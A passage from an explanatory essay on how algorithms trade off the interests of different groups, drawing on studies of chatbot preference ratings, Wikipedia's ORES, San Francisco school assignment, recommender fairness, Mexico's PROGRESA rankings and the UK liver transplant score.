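The participants also did not discuss anything with each other. They ranked answers containing erotica, for instance, without having to consider children's safety or users who might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The company's reviewers considered such risks afterwards, including whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation. They did not take the final proposals back to the participants, some of whom might have accepted a stricter rule after hearing the reasons for it, while others might have persuaded the reviewers that the risk was exaggerated. The same limit applies to the other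 surveys, which also asked people for their opinions individually.

### What a lower rating costs

Kirk and colleagues also estimated what one group loses when another chooses the language model. They repeatedly drew a panel of participants, found the model with the panel's highest average rating, and calculated how well that model would have served other people. They did this separately for samples that roughly match the US and British populations. Larger panels generally made better choices. Panels drawn from only one group tended to choose models that people outside that group rated lower.

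In one American result, as in the comment-filter example, a minority's loss didn't show in the average. Panels of 100 white people tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated slightly higher than those chosen by 100 representative people, but non-white people were worse off with the white panels' choices.

No model would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular one was the favourite of only 45% of the American sample when shown with three random competitors. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, and the other 55% may have liked it almost as much as the model they chose.

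The losses in this experiment are lower ratings, which aren't necessarily harms. People may prefer things that are bad for them, and Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence that these can do harm. A ten-point drop might also mean a slightly duller recipe for one person and bad medical advice for another. Only the people who held the conversations rated them, so the data don't show how an answer might affect anyone else.

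## What interviews and design workshops find

The surveys asked people to judge values or answers that researchers had already written. In an interview, the researcher can ask what somebody meant, and in a workshop, people can hear each other's reasons. Interviews and workshops take far more time per person than surveys, so the samples are small and the findings depend heavily on who takes part.

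### Designing an algorithm with the people it affects

Value-sensitive algorithm design adapts value sensitive design to systems that score, rank or recommend. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) divide it into five steps and try them out on English Wikipedia. They wanted to build a tool that recommends new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who maintain articles on a topic such as medicine or military history.

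The first step is to identify the people who will use the algorithm or be affected by it, and find out what they value. Fifty-nine members of 17 WikiProjects answered questions about recruitment. Some organisers preferred editors who already knew Wikipedia's rules, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep its beginners, because the number of active editors was falling.

In the second step, designers turn these values into design choices. Zhu and colleagues dropped any option that a group strongly objected to, such as sending invitations automatically. They favoured options that some people liked and nobody strongly opposed, and built several versions where preferences differed. The tool therefore ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits), so that the second group would not crowd out the first. The organisers decided whom to invite.

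The third step is to work out how to test the tool in a way the community accepts, and the fourth is to release and revise it. For instance, the team added a filter after organisers complained that the first batch of recommendations included vandals. In the last step, the designers check whether people accept the algorithm, whether it is accurate and how it affects the community.

Over six months, organisers invited 32% of the recommended beginners and 34% of the experienced newcomers, so the separate rankings worked as intended. Among suitable experienced newcomers who received no invitation, editing on the project's topic fell by 62% from one week to the next, compared with 19% among those whom an organiser invited. Invitations made no detectable difference to beginners, one of whom replied that they couldn't find the project page. Some of the apparent benefit to experienced newcomers may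 be due to organisers picking the keenest candidates.

The team surveyed organisers but relied on earlier research to learn what newcomers needed. Asking some beginners first might have revealed that they needed help navigating Wikipedia before an invitation would be useful.

Zhu and colleagues list handling value conflicts as one of the unsolved problems with their method. Dropping every option that some group strongly opposes gives each group a veto, which works only if an option remains. If Community A strongly opposes the lenient comment filter and Community B strongly opposes the strict one, the rule eliminates both.

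### ORES and the newcomers who were hard to find

*Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach to study ORES, a machine learning service that scored Wikipedia edits by how likely they were to be damaging. ORES went online in July 2015. Volunteers built tools on it that highlighted suspicious edits, and human reviewers usually decided whether to revert (undo) them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a general platform for running models, and introduced newer models that estimate how likely an edit is to be reverted.

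Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people: five who had worked on ORES or at the Wikimedia Foundation, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. The interviewees shared five values. They wanted ORES and the tools built on it to reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, leave final decisions to humans, suit different ways of working, encourage a diverse range of editors, and help establish which people and algorithms the community can trust. Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious conflict between the groups, although the values often conflicted with each other.

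The most serious tension was between saving reviewers' effort and encouraging newcomers. If the model scores a good edit as damaging (a false positive) and a bot or hurried reviewer acts on the score, a newcomer may see an honest contribution disappear within seconds. Research from 2011 found that newcomers left in large numbers after automated tools rudely reverted their first edits. ORES came four years later, so this evidence is about earlier tools.

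ORES could do similar damage when people misused it. The developer of Patrobot, a bot on Spanish Wikipedia, had it revert every edit that ORES rated more likely to be vandalism than not. About three-quarters of its reverts were mistakes, and the bot ran for weeks while the community could not turn it off. ORES also took into account how new an editor was, because newer editors make more bad edits on average. A newcomer's good edit could therefore get a worse score than the same edit by a veteran.

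This tension between values is also a trade-off between communities, since reviewers save the time and newcomers suffer the mistakes. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, knowingly made its scores less accurate by leaving out editors' past warnings, because he didn't want people judged by their "rap sheets". He estimated, as designers rarely can, that this nearly doubled the number of edits that reviewers had to check. He still thought it was the right decision, though it bothered him.

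One likely reason the interviews revealed no conflict between groups is that they included hardly any newcomers, whom Smith and colleagues found especially hard to recruit. The one editor they describe as a newcomer had made about 300 edits, enough for Zhu and colleagues to have counted that person as experienced. Smith's team found editors through Wikipedia's forums and talk pages, where someone who quit after a first revert is unlikely to see an invitation.

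The finding is therefore good evidence that people who stayed on Wikipedia share some values, including a wish to treat newcomers well, but poor evidence that newcomers would accept the balance reviewers prefer. The editors who were asked about it wanted ORES-based tools to flag too many edits rather than too few, because a human would check them. That is reasonable for a reviewer, but a beginner whose good edit is flagged may disagree. Other Wikipedians later endorsed the five values on a public forum, but they too had stayed.

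Halfaker was also an interviewee and an author of the paper, and he recruited other interviewees. His co-authors kept him out of the analysis and didn't let him write the results, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

Smith and colleagues suggest letting communities choose between models according to the errors they most want to avoid. Their example of a model that protects newcomers minimizes false negatives about them while keeping the overall error below 10%. By the paper's own definition, however, the errors that hurt newcomers are false positives, so the example seems to swap the two terms. The idea itself is sound, and someone would have to decide how much extra vandalism to accept in order to keep newcomers.

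### School places in San Francisco

A system can also fail people whose values its designers share. In 2011, San Francisco's school district began using an algorithm to assign children to schools, partly to reduce racial segregation. In 2018, the school board found that segregation had increased and voted to replace the system. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) investigated what went wrong. They interviewed 13 parents, read 12 Reddit discussions and analysed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017.

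Families ranked as many schools as they liked. Schools gave priority to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores. The district used a variant of top trading cycles. In this method, each child points to their favourite school that still has room, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the pointing forms a loop, every child in it gets a place at the school they pointed to. The remaining children then repeat the process. In theory, no family can do better by lying about its preferences.

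| | Children with neighbourhood priority | Other children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schools ranked, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Assigned their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Pupils meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The algorithm served the priority group extremely well by its own objective of satisfying preferences, yet these children went to schools with lower test scores. The priority did help, since only 31.6% of pupils met the standard at the average school in their own neighbourhoods, but it helped less than one would expect from the 96%.

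Robertson and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's assumptions, above all that every family can compare all the schools and reach any of them. The district had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared touring schools to a full-time job. Another had no car and could not imagine getting a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain. An advisory council of African American parents warned that Black pupils still face racism in racially diverse classrooms. A ranked list is therefore a poor proxy for what a family values in a school, because it reflects only what the family would choose among the schools it knows about, can get to and expects to be safe in.

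*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) concludes more broadly from the same system that collecting and combining preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. San Francisco's families lacked that equality, and the paper recommends giving them ways to deliberate and to understand each other's needs.

The parents whom Robertson and colleagues studied mostly wanted the same things as the district, so the conflict was largely between shared values and a faulty model. The one real trade-off between communities was over a return to school places assigned by neighbourhood, which parents living near popular schools were pushing for. That would reduce the options of families elsewhere, and about three-quarters of the children with priority were using the system to attend school outside the low-scoring neighbourhoods.

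The interviews are better evidence about the first group of parents than the second. Of the 12 parents who gave their background, one reported a low income, none identified as Black, and all had someone with a degree in their household. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why families' preferences were so segregated and unequal.

### When participants have to set priorities

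Student volunteers help run the conferences of SIGCHI, an association for people who study how humans use computers. A partly random algorithm with adjustable weights selects the volunteers, and the organisers then modify the result. For *Power Dynamics and Value Conflicts in Designing and Maintaining Socio-Technical Algorithmic Processes* (2022), Park, Karahalios and colleagues interviewed 24 members of this community. The interviewees saw the algorithm as a useful check on the organisers' power. But when the researchers had them help design it, they could not agree on which values to prioritise in it, or even on what counts as a value.

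These people shared a profession and an association, and many would have known the research on designing for human values, so ignorance of the method is an unlikely explanation. The task may matter more. Editors could tell Smith and colleagues that they valued both less work and a warm welcome for newcomers without choosing between them, whereas Park and colleagues asked people to set priorities for something scarce. The surveys also found more agreement on values than on where to draw the line. An interview study that finds only shared values may not have covered the question on which people disagree.

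Some SIGCHI participants suggested that organisers should explain why they made a decision, as well as how the algorithm works. A rejected student could then challenge the priorities behind it, though someone would still have to set those priorities.

### Practitioners and users of recommender systems

As in the surveys, people can use the same word but expect different things. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 10 practitioners and 20 users of a Chinese platform that recommends restaurants, shops and other local services. Both groups cared about accuracy, variety, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness, but they often judged them differently.

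| | Practitioners | Users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Clicks, purchases and ranking scores | How quickly they find something good, and how few bad suggestions they see |
| Variety | Less important than accuracy | Sometimes more important than accuracy |
| Privacy | Use permitted data and remove identifying details | Some object to the system guessing personal details at all |
| Transparency | Attach a short reason to each suggestion | Many overlook the reasons or find them empty |
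| Fairness | Similar exposure for similar sellers, equally good information for users | The same price for every customer, no paid placement |

A measure that practitioners intend as fair to sellers can look corrupt to users. Practitioners gave less popular sellers extra exposure to keep a few big names from taking all the business, but one user said that whenever a new store appeared, it seemed to have paid a lot for its position.

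The study included no interviews with sellers, who have the most to lose if their exposure falls. Its 20 users were also a narrow group. All were between 20 and 40 years old, seven were students, and five were engineers or algorithm researchers. These 12 probably understood recommender systems better than the average person ordering food, and may have been more forgiving or more suspicious of them.

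Inside a company, somebody has to choose between such groups. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year. The interviews took place in 2022, so the companies may work differently now.

Lawyers told the engineers at the start which data they could not use. A specialist fairness team typically got involved only once the system was running with real users, and most of the engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. One engineer said they would simply remove a single input if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion. The same engineer saw no convincing standard procedure for deciding between groups of users. Another said that with thousands of groups, treating them all alike was nearly impossible.

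The engineers also lacked time for work on fairness. They treated system failures as emergencies, but not unfair results, and on a typical project they invented more than five new measures of fairness. In effect, they were setting welfare weights informally, using plenty of data about users but apparently without involving users in the discussion. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) summarises earlier research that found similar obstacles, including weak support from employers, unequal power among staff and technical discussions that follow business priorities. Such obstacles can leave a design team without the authority to act on what it learns from interviews, even when the interviews are excellent.

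### One pass through a value-based assessment

*Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) offers a procedure for making such conflicts explicit. It arranges values in a circle, an idea from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, have similar aims, while values on opposite sides, such as privacy and explainability, are likely to conflict. A second axis runs from the interests of everyone to the power of individuals to contest decisions about themselves.

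Their example is a team that builds a system to accept or refuse life insurance applications. The system uses the applicant's health, employment and insurance history, and their family's medical history. Here is how the five steps might go, with invented details.

1. The team chooses fairness, privacy and explainability from the circle. It notices that the last two are opposites.
2. It breaks each value down into criteria. Applicants who would be good risks should have the same chance of acceptance whatever their job. People should control the use of their data. An applicant should be able to understand a refusal.
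3. It decides what would demonstrate that the system meets each criterion, which may be a number, a practice or a document. In old records, the model accepts 90% of the office workers who were good risks and 75% of the casual workers. The team also creates a form for objecting to the use of data, and drafts a refusal letter that gives reasons.
4. It lists the stakeholders: applicants, insurance staff, engineers and the regulator. Somebody points out that applicants' relatives belong on the list, because the system uses their medical history too.
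5. It decides how to inform each group so that they can discuss the system together. Engineers get tables of error rates, while applicants and relatives get a sample letter in plain language.

Suppose the sample letter says that the company refused an application because the applicant's sister has an inherited heart condition. The applicant wants to know the reason, but the sister may never have told the family. If the letter mentions only "family medical history", she gets more privacy and the applicant gets less of an explanation. Removing family history from the model would protect her fully, but it might make the predictions worse, and other customers might have to pay for that.

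The procedure is useful because it has turned a vague worry about privacy into a specific conflict between two people, but it doesn't determine whose interest should prevail. Yurrita and colleagues also deliberately set no thresholds for fairness, so the team must decide whether a gap of 15 percentage points is acceptable.

The circle is only a rough guide to where conflicts will arise. For example, if the company refuses someone for their own smoking, it can explain this without revealing anyone else's private information. The values also come mostly from published principles for AI, so a team that relies on the list may miss local concerns. The list has no obvious place for some San Francisco parents' wish that their children go to school with the neighbours' children.

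### Value Cards in a classroom

*Value Cards* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of discussion cards for computer science students. One version is about predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Eight cards each give the error rates of one model. Four more represent judges, defendants, community members and fairness advocates, each with a different priority. Students take on these roles and negotiate, and a set of checklists prompts further questions.

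One of the models is right about 70.4% of defendants, close to the best of the eight. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly flags 5.7% of those who are white and 15.1% of those who are Black. A judge who wants accuracy might choose it, but it misses 65% of the defendants who did reoffend, so a resident who is afraid of crime has good reason to object. The card lists the racial gap as 7% for false positives and 9% for false negatives, but its own error rates differ by 9.4 and 20.6 percentage points. Unless the card uses a different measure of disparity, a student who trusted the listed gaps would think the model fairer than it is.

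Shen and colleagues tried the cards in a college course and report that the cards helped students understand the error rates, see why different stakeholders matter and negotiate between them. That is a good result for a teaching tool, but students playing defendants can't tell a designer what defendants want. Giving each role one priority also hides disagreement within a group.

### What a dozen interviews can establish

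A single interview can prove that a problem exists. An interview with one parent who has no car is enough to show that a ranked list of schools can conceal a transport problem, but not how many families have that problem.

A small sample can miss views that a minority of a community holds. If 10% of the community hold a view, 16 people drawn at random will include at least one of them 81% of the time, because 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81. If 5% hold it, the chance is only 56%. Even if none of the 16 holds the view, as much as 17% of the community might, at 95% confidence. These figures assume that everyone who holds the view would mention it.

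They also assume a random sample, which none of these studies had. If people who gave up on Wikipedia have no chance of hearing about a study, interviewing 160 editors instead of 16 won't include them. Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer raise new themes, and Robertson and colleagues reached this point after about ten parents. This suggests that an eleventh parent from the same online groups would have added little, but it isn't evidence about parents who don't use those groups.

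Specialists have the same difficulty. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) examines how AI projects recruit participants, and its own team contacted ten researchers they already knew and interviewed five. They acknowledge the bias this introduced and say future work should include community groups.

Workshops add a further problem because some participants influence the others, who can be persuaded by good reasons but can also defer to whoever is most confident. For *Voice to Vision* (2025), a project on civic decision-making, researchers held day-long workshops with nine residents of one neighbourhood. About 50 people had applied. Only one of the nine was South Asian, although the neighbourhood had a strong South Asian presence. The organisers had reserved some places on the advice of a city councilmember, and the people who filled them strongly affected the discussion. Younger participants also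 had an advantage because they were more comfortable with the digital tools. The organisers responded by repeatedly returning to the rules the group had agreed.

Official records can include people whom interviewers never meet. San Francisco's application data cover the low-income, Black and Hispanic families who were scarce or absent in the interviews. The data show which schools those families listed and where the children enrolled, but not whether a family put the nearest school first because it liked the school or because it had no car.

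## What allocation decisions reveal about the weight given to each group

Records of who received a grant, a school place or an organ can reveal an unstated welfare weight when combined with an estimate of how much each person stood to gain, even if the records don't include the reasons for the decisions. The choice of a comment filter revealed such a weight in a similar way.

Suppose an agency can afford to help only one of two households. Household A would gain 5 from the help and Household B would gain 10, in units that mean the same for both. If the agency wants to do the most good and helps A, then

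5*w*(A) ≥ 10*w*(B),

so A must count at least twice as heavily as B. Further decisions can narrow the range. If the agency passes over a household like A to help one like B that would gain 20, then A counts at most four times as heavily.

Helping B first would reveal much less. An agency would do so if it weighted everyone equally, if it favoured B, or even if it counted A up to twice as heavily as B. Helping a group first therefore does not prove favouritism, because that group may simply gain more from the help.

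### Recovering weights from a ranking

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method for programmes that rank people. They treat the ranking as if it came from a planner trying to maximise total welfare. In their model, helping a household adds

Δ*S* = *w* × (*b*₁Δ*v*₁ + *b*₂Δ*v*₂ + … + *a*).

Each Δ*v* is the household's gain on one outcome, such as consumption or child health, and each *b* is how much the planner values that outcome. The constant *a* is the value of giving the help regardless of what it achieves. The welfare weight *w* depends on characteristics such as income or ethnicity.

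The first step is to estimate the gains, preferably from a randomised trial large enough to compare the effects on different kinds of household. The second is to find the values of *w* and *b* that make the actual ranking most probable. No real ranking follows a formula exactly, so the model includes some chance. It fills the top place by a lottery in which each household's chance is proportional to *e*^Δ*S*, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining households. If three households have a Δ*S* of 2, 1 and 0, the probability that they end up in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. With only two households, this is the Bradley-Terry model that engineers use in preference training, so the economists are in effect fitting a reward model to a government's choices.

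One difficulty is telling *w* and *b* apart. If every characteristic that predicts a household's gain could also affect its weight, then weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some characteristics affect only the gain. In their main example, these are details of who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Two families might have the same income, size and ethnicity, but one would gain more because of such a detail. If families like that one tend to rank higher, the ranking follows gains. Once the researchers know how closely the ranking follows gains, they can check whether two ethnic groups with equal gains also rank equally.

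### Mexico's PROGRESA programme

One example is PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997 to pay cash to poor families. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month (about $20). To receive them, families had to keep up school attendance or visits to the doctor, and nearly all did.

Officials ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score, which they built much like a simple classifier. They labelled each household poor or not poor by its income per person, then fitted a formula to predict that label from characteristics such as family structure, occupation, housing materials and whether the family spoke an indigenous language. Village meetings reviewed the resulting lists and changed a few cases. The objective was thus to identify poor households, not to estimate how much each would gain.

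Those estimates came from a trial in which 320 of 506 villages, chosen at random, joined the programme in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. By late 1999, the programme had raised the consumption of eligible households by about 16% on average and reduced sickness among young children, but it had barely changed how many school days older children missed. Indigenous households gained more than others, especially in consumption.

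The table shows how each characteristic affected a household's priority and then the weight that remains after accounting for gains. The figures are logarithms, so 0 means no difference and −0.17 means about 16% less.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Each additional person in the household | +0.12 | +0.10 |
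| Each year of the household head's age | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Household head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 |

Indigenous households had clear priority, yet the ranking implies that their welfare counted for about 16% less than that of similar non-Indigenous households. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% less to 20% less.

An indigenous household can rank first despite its lower weight, as an example with invented gains shows. Suppose the programme would raise log consumption by 0.3 in an indigenous household and by 0.1 in another. The estimated value of log consumption is 6.07, and *a* is fixed at 1. Ignoring health and schooling, Δ*S* is 0.84 × (6.07 × 0.3 + 1) = 2.37 for the indigenous household and 6.07 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.61 for the other. With equal weights, the indigenous household's lead would be larger, at 2.82 to 1.61.

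Björkegren and colleagues did the same calculation for the real households and found that equal weights would have raised the priority for indigenous households from 0.61 to 1.99. Indigenous households already had priority, but less than their gains would justify.

An evaluator who looked only at average outcomes could miss a large change in who received the money. Under equal weights, average consumption would have been about 1.6% higher, with the same number of missed school days and slightly more sick days.

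Officials debating whether a cash programme is for food or for schooling may not realise that their choice also affects how much priority each ethnic group gets. If the programme had kept its weights on households but valued only consumption, it would have given indigenous families far more priority (2.37). Valuing only school attendance would have favoured richer and smaller families and put indigenous families slightly behind (−0.11).

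About 55% of the programme's estimated value comes from making the payment at all, about 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. Families decide how to spend the money, so *b* here measures how much more the policy values an outcome than the families do. The *b* for health is near zero, as one would expect if officials and parents valued children's health about equally, although the estimate is imprecise. The small share for health therefore doesn't show that the policy ignored it. The high *b* for consumption suggests that the policy valued consumption more than families did.

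### Comparing the weights with what residents want

For comparison with the estimated weights, the team asked 429 residents of Mexico in 2023 which households a programme like this should favour. The typical respondent gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others, which is more than the 1999 ranking implied. Respondents also put more value on children's health than the policy implied.

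The government had already changed the score in 2003, in a revision meant to give older and smaller households more priority. The revision also moved the implied weight on indigenous households to about 6% above that on others, and made low income count for less. Both of the resulting weights are close to what residents 20 years later said they wanted. Because the revision had other aims, the match may be a coincidence.

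Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, call such a comparison a value audit and suggest that outsiders could conduct one without permission. For instance, a charity could work out the weights implied by a proposed vaccine distribution plan and present them at a public hearing. This is realistic where the rule is public and someone has already run a trial. Elsewhere, the charity would have to rely on weaker evidence to estimate who gains.

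### How far to trust an implied weight

Every implied weight depends on how the analyst measures gains. Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in logarithms, so an extra peso counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. A gain of 30 pesos counts as 0.26 for a person who consumed 100 pesos before and 0.14 for one who consumed 200. If the indigenous households started out poorer, this choice makes their gains count for more, which lowers the weight they are inferred to have received.

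The weight on indigenous households turned positive when the team measured consumption in plain pesos. It also turned positive when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking, though the confidence interval then almost included zero. In both cases it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than one would infer from the ranking alone. Estimating the gains with a more flexible machine learning method made little difference. There is good evidence that the ranking exaggerates how much PROGRESA favoured indigenous families, but only weak evidence on whether it slightly favoured or disfavoured them.

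The analyst also decides which characteristics may affect the weights. If a racially biased policy is analysed without data on race, it can look like a preference for a certain level of income. Similarly, if officials favoured needy families in ways the survey didn't record, and those families also had the largest gains in consumption, concern for the needy would look like concern about consumption. The estimated *b* would be too high, and the weight on indigenous households would be too low because they gained the most consumption. When the team left consumption out of the analysis, the weights went back to roughly what the ranking suggests, so the result depends heavily on this assumption.

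Finally, as with the comment filter, a low weight may reflect ignorance rather than low regard, because officials may have misjudged who would gain. PROGRESA's designers were predicting poverty, so the low weight on indigenous households was probably an unintended result of the formula. An unintended weight still has consequences, and an official who learns of one can either change the rule or defend it.

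### The UK's liver transplant score

PROGRESA's score left out how much each household would gain. The score that allocates many donated livers in the United Kingdom ranks patients by how much they would benefit from a transplant, so in principle it gives everyone's benefit equal weight. The dispute is about how it measures benefit.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the score in 2018. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the earlier system, in which livers went to transplant centres by region and each centre chose among its own patients by need. Under the new scheme, most adults compete on one national list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing deaths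 on the waiting list.

NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of the liver, and if they turn it down, the offer goes to the next patient on the list.

Stopping the count after five years has a large effect on younger patients. The first three rows of the table show how many of the next 1,826 days (five years) two patients can expect to live. These figures are close to the median predictions for patients in those age groups at Edinburgh's transplant unit, but the last row is invented.

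| | Patient aged 60 or over | Patient aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without a transplant | 260 days | 860 days |
| With a transplant | 1,600 days | 1,570 days |
| Gain over five years | 1,340 days | 710 days |
| Gain over a whole life (invented) | 11 years | 27 years |

The older patient gets the liver because their gain within five years is nearly twice the younger patient's. The score excludes gains after the fifth year, when most of the younger patient's would come.

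The reasoning from the start of this section gives different weights for this decision depending on the period measured. Equal weights would produce the same decision when measured over five years. Over a whole life, the decision implies that a year of the older patient's life counts at least 27/11 (about 2.5) times as much as a year of the younger patient's. The scheme's official aim is to gain more years of life, with no stated five-year limit, so the whole-life measure seems closer to its purpose.

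Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that expected survival with a new liver, which makes up half of the score, hardly differs between patients. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the figure is close to 4.5 years for most groups. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, which is the need that the old system also tried to measure.

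### Who gained and who lost

The scheme began well. The table's figures come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* and cover adults who joined the waiting list for a non-emergency transplant.

| Year of joining the list | Had a transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 65% to 71% | 10% to 11% |
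| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% |

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the score. The switch from regional lists to a national one happened at the same time, and might have helped very ill patients in regions that used to have few livers. The pandemic also disrupted transplants from 2020. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly, so any benefit probably came from getting livers to people who would otherwise have died waiting.

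Younger adults appear to have benefited least from the early improvement. After 42 months, NHS Blood and Transplant reported lower mortality on the waiting list in every age group except 26 to 39. This exception fits what one would expect from the formula, though it does not mean that deaths rose in that group. The age mix of people receiving livers from the scheme's donors also changed significantly, although the ages of people joining the list did not. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

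Much of the publicity came from a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. It described how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about the score, no doctor could override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

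Transplant centres, rather than the score, still decide who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. These livers were used in about a quarter of the transplants in the first 90 months. If surgeons use this freedom to help younger patients, those patients may do better overall than expected from their scores.

People with liver cancer were also at a disadvantage, for a different reason. The original score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers fitted separate models to the two groups, using different data sources. During the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. *National liver offering scheme at 5 years*, a conference abstract, reports that 13% of cancer patients waiting for a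 first transplant died or became too ill, the highest share for any diagnosis.

The cancer problem was a mistake even by the scheme's own standard, because the predictions were wrong. The predictions for younger patients, however, may be accurate. Without a transplant, these patients probably will live longer than older patients, and with one, most will survive five years. Better predictions of the same quantity would therefore not change their priority.

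### The case for the score

According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant responded to the complaint about age by saying that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible, with about 700 people waiting at any time. Figures from the scheme's first five years give this some support, as 11% of patients aged 50 or over died or became too ill while waiting, compared with 5% of those under 25. If every death counts equally, moving livers from older patients to younger ones could easily make things worse.

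The comparison may reverse if losses are measured in years of life rather than deaths. Suppose that someone under 25 who dies on the list loses 45 years of life and someone over 50 loses 15. The average loss per patient would be 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 years in the younger group and 0.11 × 15 = 1.65 years in the older one. The scheme is meant to both reduce deaths and add years of life, but these aims conflict when patients differ in age.

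A better argument for favouring older patients is that a younger one can wait. Someone expected to live two more years without a transplant may get a later liver, whereas someone with nine months left may not. The younger patient therefore loses less than the full benefit of a transplant by missing this liver. But this argument holds only if the younger patient does eventually get one. If the score keeps placing newly listed older patients ahead, the younger one may have to become dangerously ill first. Waiting also has harms that survival figures leave out, such as a delayed career or family.

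The developers explained that they chose a five-year limit because they had data readily available for that period but not for a longer one. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected that the limit would understate what younger patients gain. Narayanan and colleagues say it's unclear why this warning had no effect. They add that a 2024 paper about the algorithm discusses the limit without mentioning how it affects younger patients.

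### What changed, and what could

In October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score, which corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but the five-year limit remained. A formal review of the scheme followed. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, asked in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) for the review to consider putting more emphasis on years gained after the fifth, now that more data exist.

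A longer horizon would fix the cause of the problem, but longer-range forecasts are less certain. Narayanan and colleagues mention two other options. One is to stop using age in the predictions. They dislike this option because removing a sensitive characteristic usually fails to make a system fairer and can backfire. The other is to require liver recipients' ages to roughly match what society considers fair, which would amount to giving younger patients a welfare weight just high enough to meet that target.

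The scheme already reserves livers for another group. Patients with "variant syndromes" need a transplant because of less common liver problems, which British Liver Trust describes as a lower priority. These patients make up about 8% of adults joining the list, and they are allocated a randomly chosen tenth of the livers that reach the non-emergency stage. The designers could in principle do the same for younger adults.

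Any of these changes would take livers from other patients, most likely those over 60. It is uncertain whether the public would accept that. In a survey reported in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, participants thought decisions should consider urgency, the chance of survival, years of life gained and age. A longer horizon would give more weight to years gained, possibly at the expense of urgency. Most participants rejected future contribution to society as a reason for priority, although the patient group had used it, among other arguments, to support younger patients in 2015.

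In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required, "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged". Any score will disadvantage some patients, however, because there are too few livers for everyone who needs one.

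## What audits of deployed systems find

Critics of the liver score could examine its published definition. Companies rarely describe their filters and ranking rules in as much detail, so outsiders have to study how the systems behave. In an audit, they compare that behaviour with the judgments of people from identified groups.

An audit may find only a mismatch, where a system does something members of a group would not have chosen. If they lose something as a result, such as an account, the audit has found a harm. To show that one community suffers because the system serves another, an auditor also has to study the community that gains.

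### Reclaimed slurs and an automated filter

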